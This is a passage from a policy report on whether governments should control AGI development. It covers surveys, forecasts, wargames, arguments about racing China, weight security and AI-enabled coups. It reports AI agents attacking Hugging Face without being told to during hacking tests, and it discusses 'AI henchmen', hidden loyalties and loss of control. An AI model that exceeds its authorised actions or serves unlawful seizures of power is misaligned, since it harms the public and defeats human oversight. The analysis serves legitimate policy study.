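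Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average trust score of 0.73. The American public had given it 1.56 in a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults, although the questions differed slightly. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with scores of 1.74 and 1.06. They put most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, which both scored above 2. They also trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military. An international laboratory like CERN might therefore have recruited them more easily than a defence ministry, though people don't always want to work for an institution they trust.

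The surveyed researchers' objections to military work depended on what the work was for. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20% felt that way about surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% about military logistics. In the same survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons.

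Threatening to resign in a survey is easier than resigning, as Joseph Rotblat's lone departure from the Manhattan Project suggests. But researchers can have influence without leaving. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, after some 3,000 employees signed a petition against it. In the survey, 59% of respondents supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

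While 84% of respondents thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Fewer respondents would therefore have objected to a government that kept model weights secret but let its scientists publish their methods than to one that classified everything.

Industry employees seemed more willing to work with the armed forces. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of the respondents, 38% were positive about Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 7% were extremely negative. The two phrases in the title come from respondents' answers about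 the best reasons for and against such work.

The two surveys are compatible, because a Pentagon-funded project could involve logistics or basic research, which few of Zhang's respondents would have strongly opposed. The CSET figures are less reliable, though, since only 1.4% of the people it contacted responded, compared with 17% in Zhang's survey. If people who liked the idea of Pentagon work were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share with a positive view would be about 23% rather than 38%. A RAND survey of software engineers collected 1,178 responses, but its response rate was only 1.1%, according to CSET, and a bigger sample reduces random error without correcting this kind of bias.

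Both surveys also predate today's leading models, and answers to general questions about military AI are weak evidence of who would join a secret project to build AGI.

### Public opinion on ownership and control

Poll results on government shareholdings vary widely with the question asked. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) and The Washington Times (2025) reported separate polls from August 2025, when the Trump administration announced its stake in Intel. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, as Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. TechRadar reported that support fell slightly when the question linked the fund to Sanders.

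| Poll | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | The federal government takes a significant stake in a private company | 23% |
| Plymouth Union Public Research, August 2025 | The government has a stake in national-security firms that receive taxpayer support | 62% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | AI companies must transfer half their stock to a public fund | 69% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The same, with Sanders's name attached | 64% |

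The Plymouth Union question contains two arguments for a stake, national security and the use of taxpayers' money, and the Napolitan question contains neither. Different firms ran the two polls, so wording may not explain the whole 39-point gap.

Verasight's proposal also promised people a share of the AI industry's wealth. Verasight's chief executive, Benjamin Leff, said the public sees such funds as a way to return the industry's gains to society. The 69% therefore wanted that share, but they may not have wanted officials to run the companies. Even more respondents supported regulation, with 81% willing to let the government block the release of AI systems that were too risky and 89% wanting companies to disclose their internal safety tests, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*.

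Support for a proposal can look weaker when people choose from a list than when they are asked about it alone. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 1,000 adults could select any of seven AI policies that they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, got 39.9%. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

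Americans have also become more suspicious of technology companies. In 2019, 58% of voters considered big government the greater threat to the country's future and 35% chose big tech companies. By 2026, 52% chose big tech and 47% chose big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. This shift may help explain the appeal of public shareholdings, but nearly half of voters still saw the government, which would manage those shareholdings, as the greater threat.

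Polls about slowing AI down often measure opinions about data centres. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports a Morning Consult poll in which 45% supported halting construction to reduce electricity demand and 38% supported continuing it. The question included a reason for halting construction, and someone who worries about electricity may have no objection to AGI.

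Even on data centres, responses depend heavily on phrasing. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, a statement in favour of building data centres while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share had a net score of +44. A statement about slowing or stopping "rampant construction", which complained of higher costs and richer tech billionaires, scored only +4. Both scores are positive, so a politician could cite either as evidence of public backing.

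Few respondents are likely to have thought much about who should control AGI, so many probably form an opinion while answering. Pollsters could learn more by giving people arguments on both sides and asking again. One argument could be the warning by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government (Fortune, 2026). If support for a public stake collapsed after people heard this, the original majority would be a poor guide for government policy. Open questions would also help, because they don't suggest answers. In the survey behind Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone. Asking that way who should control the most powerful AI would show how many people think of the government, or the army, without prompting.

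### What forecasters expect the government to do

Public opinion is a poor guide to what a government will do. In a workshop for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that the US government would lead the first project to build an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants assumed that such a system would first appear in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model.

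Their average estimate was 34%, which they divided as follows:

- a consortium of laboratories under government leadership: 14%;
- a single private contractor: 9%;
- a government laboratory: 4%;
- nationalisation of a company partway through the work: 4%;
- legal compulsion of a company: 3%.

If the government did lead, the estimated chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control the project was 46%. Multiplying this by the estimated chance of the government leading gives a probability of about 16% for a military or intelligence project. The strict definition excludes much of what could count as soft nationalisation, such as the president having the power to halt a company's training without taking a copy of the model.

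The participants were very unsure, with 90% confidence intervals that ran from 11% to 61% on average. The policy experts' average estimate was 40%, well above the forecasters' 28%. Before estimating, participants saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past developments in AI, so an estimate could depend heavily on whether AGI seemed more like a megaproject or like past AI developments. Three hours of discussion barely changed the participants' estimates.

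### Games with rival teams

Intelligence Rising is a board game by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It typically has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn, the teams decide which research to fund and which policies or deals to pursue. Facilitators judge the results and use dice for some uncertain outcomes. A full game takes four to five hours, and the designers have found that people learn more in person than online.

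The designers have described patterns that facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between teams were destabilising, and good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Companies and governments also wanted different things, a conflict that nationalisation is supposed to settle.

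It is hard to tell how much of this came from the players and how much from the rules. If the designers make powerful AI dangerous unless teams cooperate, teams that refuse will do badly however sensible their other decisions are. The finding that players struggled to keep agreements is more informative because it depends more on what the players did.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a similar game in which AI systems are players too. It had held about 25 exercises before publishing its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, the American government forms a close partnership with the leading developer and gains control over important decisions about training and release. The games helped shape the scenario, so they are not independent evidence for it.

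Participants' accounts suggest the results depend heavily on the set-up and on who plays each part. In one version, the American government started out much more worried and more competent than the player expected a real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause. In another game, one AI had nearly half the world's computing power and was far ahead of its rivals, while the public had no access to the leading model. In a different phase, the public did have access to frontier systems, which made little difference to the outcome. One participant thought China could have played more boldly by pushing for a deal early. If one person's negotiating style can decide whether two superpowers reach an agreement, a single game is weak evidence about whether they would reach one in reality.

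### RAND's crisis meetings

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis, usually without preparation. There is no rival team. In the runs it reports, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They discussed what to do, received an update and discussed it again, making recommendations to the president.

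RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so the exercise cannot show whether a recommendation would have worked. RAND uses it to find out what officials would want to know and which plans and abilities they would wish they had. By October 2025, RAND had held 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series.

The scenario most relevant to state involvement is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support. The recommendations reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) were closer to partnership with companies than to government ownership. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations,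 and they wanted a framework for working with the companies. Some ideas involved giving companies access to classified data.

Players disagreed about racing even though they had the same information. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who gave more weight to safety would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage also favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. As in the mathematical models of races, players' choices depended on how much they thought there was to win and lose.

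In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and the government did not know who was responsible. Over four runs, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need those companies' help just to understand the attack. A state that took over an AI company and drove away its staff would lose some of that help.

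*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes Viral Uplift, which continued the series in 2026. Proposals from the exercise included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, improving early warning of biological threats, and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence. A government would need these whether it built AGI itself or left the work to companies.

RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long been concerned about the dangers of AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The choice of scenarios probably matters more than the funding. Every exercise begins with a crisis, so players have little opportunity to conclude that AGI is far away or that ordinary institutions could cope with it. Games about AI also attract people who already take its dangers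 seriously, and these players may cooperate more readily than a real cabinet would.

Organisers could test for these effects by changing one assumption at a time. *AGI × Animals Wargame* has already adapted *AI 2027*'s game, playing it once in its original form and then rewriting the scenario around animal welfare. A useful variation of Two Moonshots would add a third turn in which the report of a Chinese crash programme turns out to be false. It would show whether players reconsider when they learn of a mistake like the missile gap.

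Firm conclusions would require many more games. If players nationalised a company in 14 of 20 games in which China was certainly racing, and in eight of 20 in which its intentions were unclear, the difference could still plausibly be due to chance.

Serving officials would make the exercises more realistic, since they know what their departments can do and how long it takes. This has some precedent outside the United States. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise on AI and national security that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025. But officials may be reluctant to contradict a superior or reveal what they would really do. Organisers could ask each official for a private written recommendation before the discussion and compare it with the group's decision.

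## The strategic case for and against a national AGI project

Strategists are divided over whether to race China to AGI, as the players in RAND's exercises were. They disagree mostly about how valuable a lead would be and how a rival would respond to it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, he predicted that the US government would take control of AGI development and argued that it should. His reasoning has five steps:

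1. AGI is near. AI agents will start to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence will follow by 2030.
2. It will decide military power. A lead of months could settle a war, and the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
3. Companies cannot protect it. Stealing the model weights will become the top priority of Chinese intelligence, and a private firm probably cannot hold out alone.
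4. Companies should not command it. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and commercial rivals will be tempted to neglect safety.
5. The state will therefore take charge, and it should.

Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalisation was possible but not necessary. He expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. The venture's relationship with the Pentagon would be much like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project.

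The prediction that the government will take charge could come true even if the first four claims are false, because officials may act on them if they come to believe them. False estimates of Soviet strength, for example, once led the United States to build missiles. The recommendation that the government take charge is sound only if the claims are true and a government project would do better than companies working under government rules. Aschenbrenner describes the project as inevitable but not necessarily good. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, but prefers a government project because he thinks start-ups would be worse.

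In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". It wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Like Aschenbrenner, the commission expected companies to do most of the work. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman noted in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet influenced policy much, and that policy aimed at a general technological lead over China.

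In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that he did not know, and that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned more bluntly that an industry that eliminates office jobs and snubs the military will be nationalised. Both men's companies sell to the government, so they may have been bargaining as well as making predictions.

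### Aschenbrenner's forecasts in late 2026

So far, Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about the technology than about the politics. Coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Aschenbrenner also expected a terrifying demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face is not a critical system like a power grid, but the agents attacked it without being told to.

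Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Officials have sometimes intervened, as when they temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. But in September 2026 President Trump said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on winning a race would be unlikely to do this.

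The leading companies have not merged, and none is publicly known to have moved its core researchers to a government site. However, Aschenbrenner predicted only that the project would exist "in some form" by 2028. He may well turn out to be right if a set of defence contracts with strict security rules counts, but a great deal would have to change in two years to produce a single merged laboratory.

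### Whether a lead would be decisive

His first premise is about when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Even a modest chance of AGI by 2030 is a good reason to start protecting model weights now, because security takes years to build. It is a weaker reason to start a crash programme, which could waste money on the wrong methods, as Strategic Computing did.

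The premise about military power is more disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide AI progress into a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to imagine one level at which AI suddenly lets its owner dominate everyone below it. But dominance may require a long lead. A country at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29.

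A long lead in AI may be hard to keep. Followers can copy published methods, steal weights, or train their own models on the answers of the leader's models (distillation). If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, each advance also takes the leader more effort than its followers need to catch up. Military strength also depends partly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which software cannot build without factories. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent.

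Defenders of the premise reply that AI could speed up its own development. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AI researchers making a decade's progress in a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a rival might never catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the leader gains nothing unless it keeps control of its AI, and that the rapid progress that would make a small lead matter also makes control harder.

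They then revise two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, equal to the value of mutual restraint, because dominance is uncertain. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is correct, but only just. With the new figures, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back and 1 point if its rival races. Any chance that the rival will race is therefore still a reason to race, unless restraint makes the rival less likely to do so. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China would race if the United States did. Racing would then earn the United States 1.2 points on average, and restraint would earn more if it cut the chance of China racing to below 60%. According to the paper, only the ranking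 of its numbers matters, so 60% is only an illustration. But the case against racing depends on how far one country can influence the other.

*Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to think there is still time for such influence. When it appeared in 2025, governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing the weights of many leading models. According to the paper, this would be unlikely in a real race. Rendall and colleagues saw no clear sign in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. Advocates of racing can answer that Beijing would hide such a project, although the computing centres would be hard to conceal.

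### How the case for racing undermines itself

Most critics reject one of Aschenbrenner's premises, but *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the most important ones: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. It argues that, on these premises, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

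Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the project's use of electricity, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away.
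- China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win. But the race would then be so close that the United States could not afford to slow down for safety.

They also describe a dilemma about spying. If China can steal the project's work, the American lead disappears, but if security is good enough to prevent theft, China has more reason to use force.

A cautious state might still decide to race. In one example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad. They build it because the risk is lower. An agreement not to build it would become the safer choice if inspections could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

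Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint should be achievable, because each side would prefer it to a race. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But Katzke and Futerman chose the figure of 10 themselves. If the payoff for mutual restraint were only 3, the state would need to see more than a 50% chance.

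The paper's weakest assumption is that states fully understand what is at stake. Officials might believe in superintelligence enough to fund it but not enough to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A race might therefore be fairly safe at first and become much more dangerous near the end, when both sides would find it hard to stop.

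Aschenbrenner answers some of these objections by arguing that a comfortable lead would let the United States spend a few months on safety when it mattered most. He would also offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes both that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

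### Buying military technology without owning the industry

Even if AI becomes decisive in war, that would not mean the state must run its development. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives, computers and the internet, yet the US government is just a customer for most of these, and often not the largest. It keeps the last few steps of weapons production secret, so a foreign power can buy the same steel and electricity as the makers of a stealth bomber and still be unable to build one. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state controls so much of their production.

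One of Aschenbrenner's own examples, the B-29 bomber, shows that a government can pay for an enormous and urgent weapons programme without taking over the industry. The programme cost more than the Manhattan Project, and Boeing designed the aircraft as a private company. Aschenbrenner uses Boeing to show that civilian products can follow from military work, since the company later applied what it had learned from bombers to the 707 airliner.

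The argument depends on whether AGI will be more like electricity, which is useful only with other equipment, or more like a finished bomb. If an army needs secret data, special software and trained staff to make use of a model, the state can guard those and leave the model in private hands. This described the chatbots of 2024 fairly well, but it fits less well as models become able to use software and carry out long tasks with little help. A thief who copied such a model would have something more like a trained workforce than a supply of electricity, and could use it to work on whatever was still missing.

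Aschenbrenner would probably accept much of this, because he allows for a project that resembles ordinary defence contracting. He differs from his critics mainly in wanting the leading companies to merge.

### One project or several

The most careful study of whether to have one AGI project or several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought. It assumes that the US government will be heavily involved either way.

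A merged project could pool all the West's computing power and lengthen the American lead over China. The longer lead could give it time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it could provoke China into blockading Taiwan, where factories make many of the world's advanced chips, to slow the project down. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China.

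A merger would clearly reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can also compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and try to build the reliable systems customers want. Forethought considered good regulation quite feasible in December 2024, but President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI the following month makes that view look weaker.

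A single national project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies and could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and begin earlier. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks merging the companies' projects is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, because China would respond by trying harder to steal them.

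One argument for a single national project is that a spy facing several projects needs to steal from only the weakest. If three projects each had an independent 20% chance of losing their model weights, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 49%. A single project would be safer even if its importance doubled its risk from 20% to 40%. But if the weakest company's model were well behind the best one, losing it would also matter less.

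Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitor at the same level, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing or the incentive to expose it. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would fall further behind it. And because there is only one president, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of several projects would, making a coup easier. Laws could require the project to share its models and accept oversight, but a powerful project might ignore them, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive, regardless of the law.

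Forethought's verdict is that the overall effect is very unclear and that merging is probably harmful because of the concentration of power. It lists several discoveries that could reverse this:

- the government turns out to be unable to secure several projects at once;
- regulation fails to control racing between companies;
- China cannot speed up as much as the United States, perhaps because it lacks chips;
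- someone designs checks that a single project could not easily escape;
- the danger from misaligned AI, or from the spread of catastrophic weapons, proves much greater than the danger of dictatorship.

The last point may explain much of the disagreement. The Forethought paper puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept all of the paper's arguments about power and still prefer a single project, if that project would actually slow down for safety.

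Forethought also disputes the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the income and both make a profit. The government could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. This would preserve competition, but every sale would create another copy of the weights to guard.

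### What secrecy would require

Aschenbrenner's best-supported premise is that companies cannot yet protect their models. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
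| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 experts for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion |

*Against racing to AGI* reported in 2025 that most observers placed AI companies at security level 2 or 3, and that the companies could not reach level 4 or 5 within months. If Aschenbrenner is right that stealing the weights will become China's top priority, only level 5 would be enough.

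Under such security, researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that these conditions could drive away the most talented people, and that concentrating the project in a few places would make it easier to destroy in one attack. People would remain a weakness, since a rival could bribe them, blackmail them or appeal to their beliefs, as the Soviet Union did with Klaus Fuchs.

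The highest level of security also conflicts with commercial use. A company that sells access to its best model risks having competitors distil it. If the government kept the model on an isolated network, the public could not use it, and taxpayers would have to replace the lost income from customers. A company could sell a weaker model and keep its best one secret, but then outsiders would not know how far ahead the secret model was.

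A government could keep a model's weights secured at level 5 and still publish its safety test results, or let cleared outside experts examine the model on site. But Aschenbrenner also wants to guard the main algorithmic discoveries, which a spy could memorize. Protecting them means restricting what researchers say and publish, even though some of these discoveries may explain why a model is unsafe.

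*Against racing to AGI* adds that technical work alone cannot prevent several of the worst outcomes, such as a war between great powers or a takeover by the people who run the project. Preventing these also requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and depend on people outside the project knowing roughly what is happening inside it. In a secret race, outsiders would have neither the time nor the information.

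### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival would disrupt any US project to build superintelligence, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

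Each state would spy on the other's leading projects and threaten to sabotage any that seemed to be a bid for dominance. It could begin covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres or the power plants that supply them, and it would use missiles only as a last resort. If each side expected this, neither would make such a bid, and both would have more time for safety research and negotiation.

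One difficulty is detecting a rival's project. Missiles are fairly easy to count, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one running a shopping site. Suppose that five of 100 large data centres are secretly being used to pursue superintelligence, and that intelligence analysts judge any centre correctly 90% of the time. They would flag about 14 centres, nine or ten of them wrongly, so a state that attacked every flagged centre would hit the wrong target about two times in three. Better intelligence would reduce the errors, but a state would have strong reasons to hide its project.

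The other main objection concerns escalation. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a well-funded state project could become very resistant to hacking, especially if it used its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have seldom caused severe damage to a chosen target. If milder sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a threat to fire missiles at a nuclear power is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. The policy also fails if one government does not believe in it, because that government will go ahead without realising how its rival will react.

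The threat would also weaken over time, because better chips and algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous system, until a state no longer needed data centres large enough for an enemy to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence, because an AGI race could also lead to nuclear war and they say they cannot tell which risk is greater. Deterrence might be worth the danger for a few years if governments used the time to agree on inspections. Without such an agreement, each side would be waiting for the other to find a way round the threat.

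### Public ownership and its opponents

Some people want the state to take over AI for reasons other than competition with China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, a critic of the American security agencies, makes a left-wing case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful, but he is right that a company should not get to choose the threshold.

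Ackerman also quotes an Anthropic researcher who sees a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. He suspects the companies are either building something that could end humanity or exaggerating to raise the value of their shares, and he distrusts them in both cases. If the danger is real, the public has a strong claim to control the technology, but if it is mostly hype, the government would be seizing overvalued companies.

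Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published three days later, he replied that the owners should get nothing, whereas France made huge payments to owners when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act. This plan faces serious legal obstacles. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

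Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute's case against government ownership, thinks competition produces good ideas that no official could have picked in advance. He notes that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. He expects companies under state ownership to put their effort into pleasing politicians. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who took over the US airline regulator in the 1970s and decided that the government should abolish it because it protected the airlines so thoroughly.

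Thierer's examples are better evidence against protecting established companies than against a government research project. The internet, which he treats as a triumph of free enterprise, began as a Pentagon-funded network. He also says little about foreign spies or loss of control. The general taxes and regulations he prefers could spread the wealth from AI and set safety standards, but they would not bring a company's security up to level 5.

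Thierer's argument about free speech is stronger, and it exposes a gap in Ackerman's. Ackerman objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, but federal ownership could tie them to it more closely. Thierer points out that the Trump administration has already used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with the same power over an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people about the news or the government itself.

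## How state control of AI could be misused to seize or keep power

A government that changed AI models' answers about the news would gain influence over public opinion. A leader who used AI to do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants would have more direct power, and might be able to ignore the courts or stay in office after losing an election. Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, so the case for fearing one rests on threat analysis supported by historical analogy, which can show how such a coup might work but can't establish how likely it is.

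### The people who can refuse

A ruler who wants to close a parliament needs other people to do it. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, less than three hours after his announcement. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed.

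Officials can refuse to cooperate too. When rebel troops took Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants would not work for the chancellor they installed, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. Refusal can also fail. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese leadership replaced him and sent the army in.

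*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reliance on a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce is a significant safeguard against tyranny. It adds that human officials have a personal reason to obey the law, because they could go to prison for breaking it. An AI system has no such fear, so unless its designers gave it another reason to obey the law, it would do so only to keep its boss out of trouble. The paper calls such systems "AI henchmen".

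*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how a military could gradually lose the safeguard of having people who can question orders. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take orders from its pilot. These drones replace other pilots, who could have questioned an order. The next step is a lead drone that takes a general instruction and divides the work among a swarm, which moves the nearest human up another level of command. If this continued to the top of the chain of command, one person could direct the whole force. Torges thinks the risk rises long before then, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

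Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will refuse. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them, and the model also has a 5% chance of refusing but every copy makes the same decision, the chance of any refusal is 5%. Real officers influence one another, so 99.4% is too high, but they still differ from one another more than copies of a model do.

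Independent judgement among officers also carries a risk, because disobedient officers carry out most military coups. An automated force that obeyed only properly authorised orders would protect an elected government from its generals. Automation could therefore make coups by officers rarer while making it easier for a head of government to seize unlawful powers, which political scientists call a "self-coup".

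### How a few people could use AI to take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought report, identifies three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

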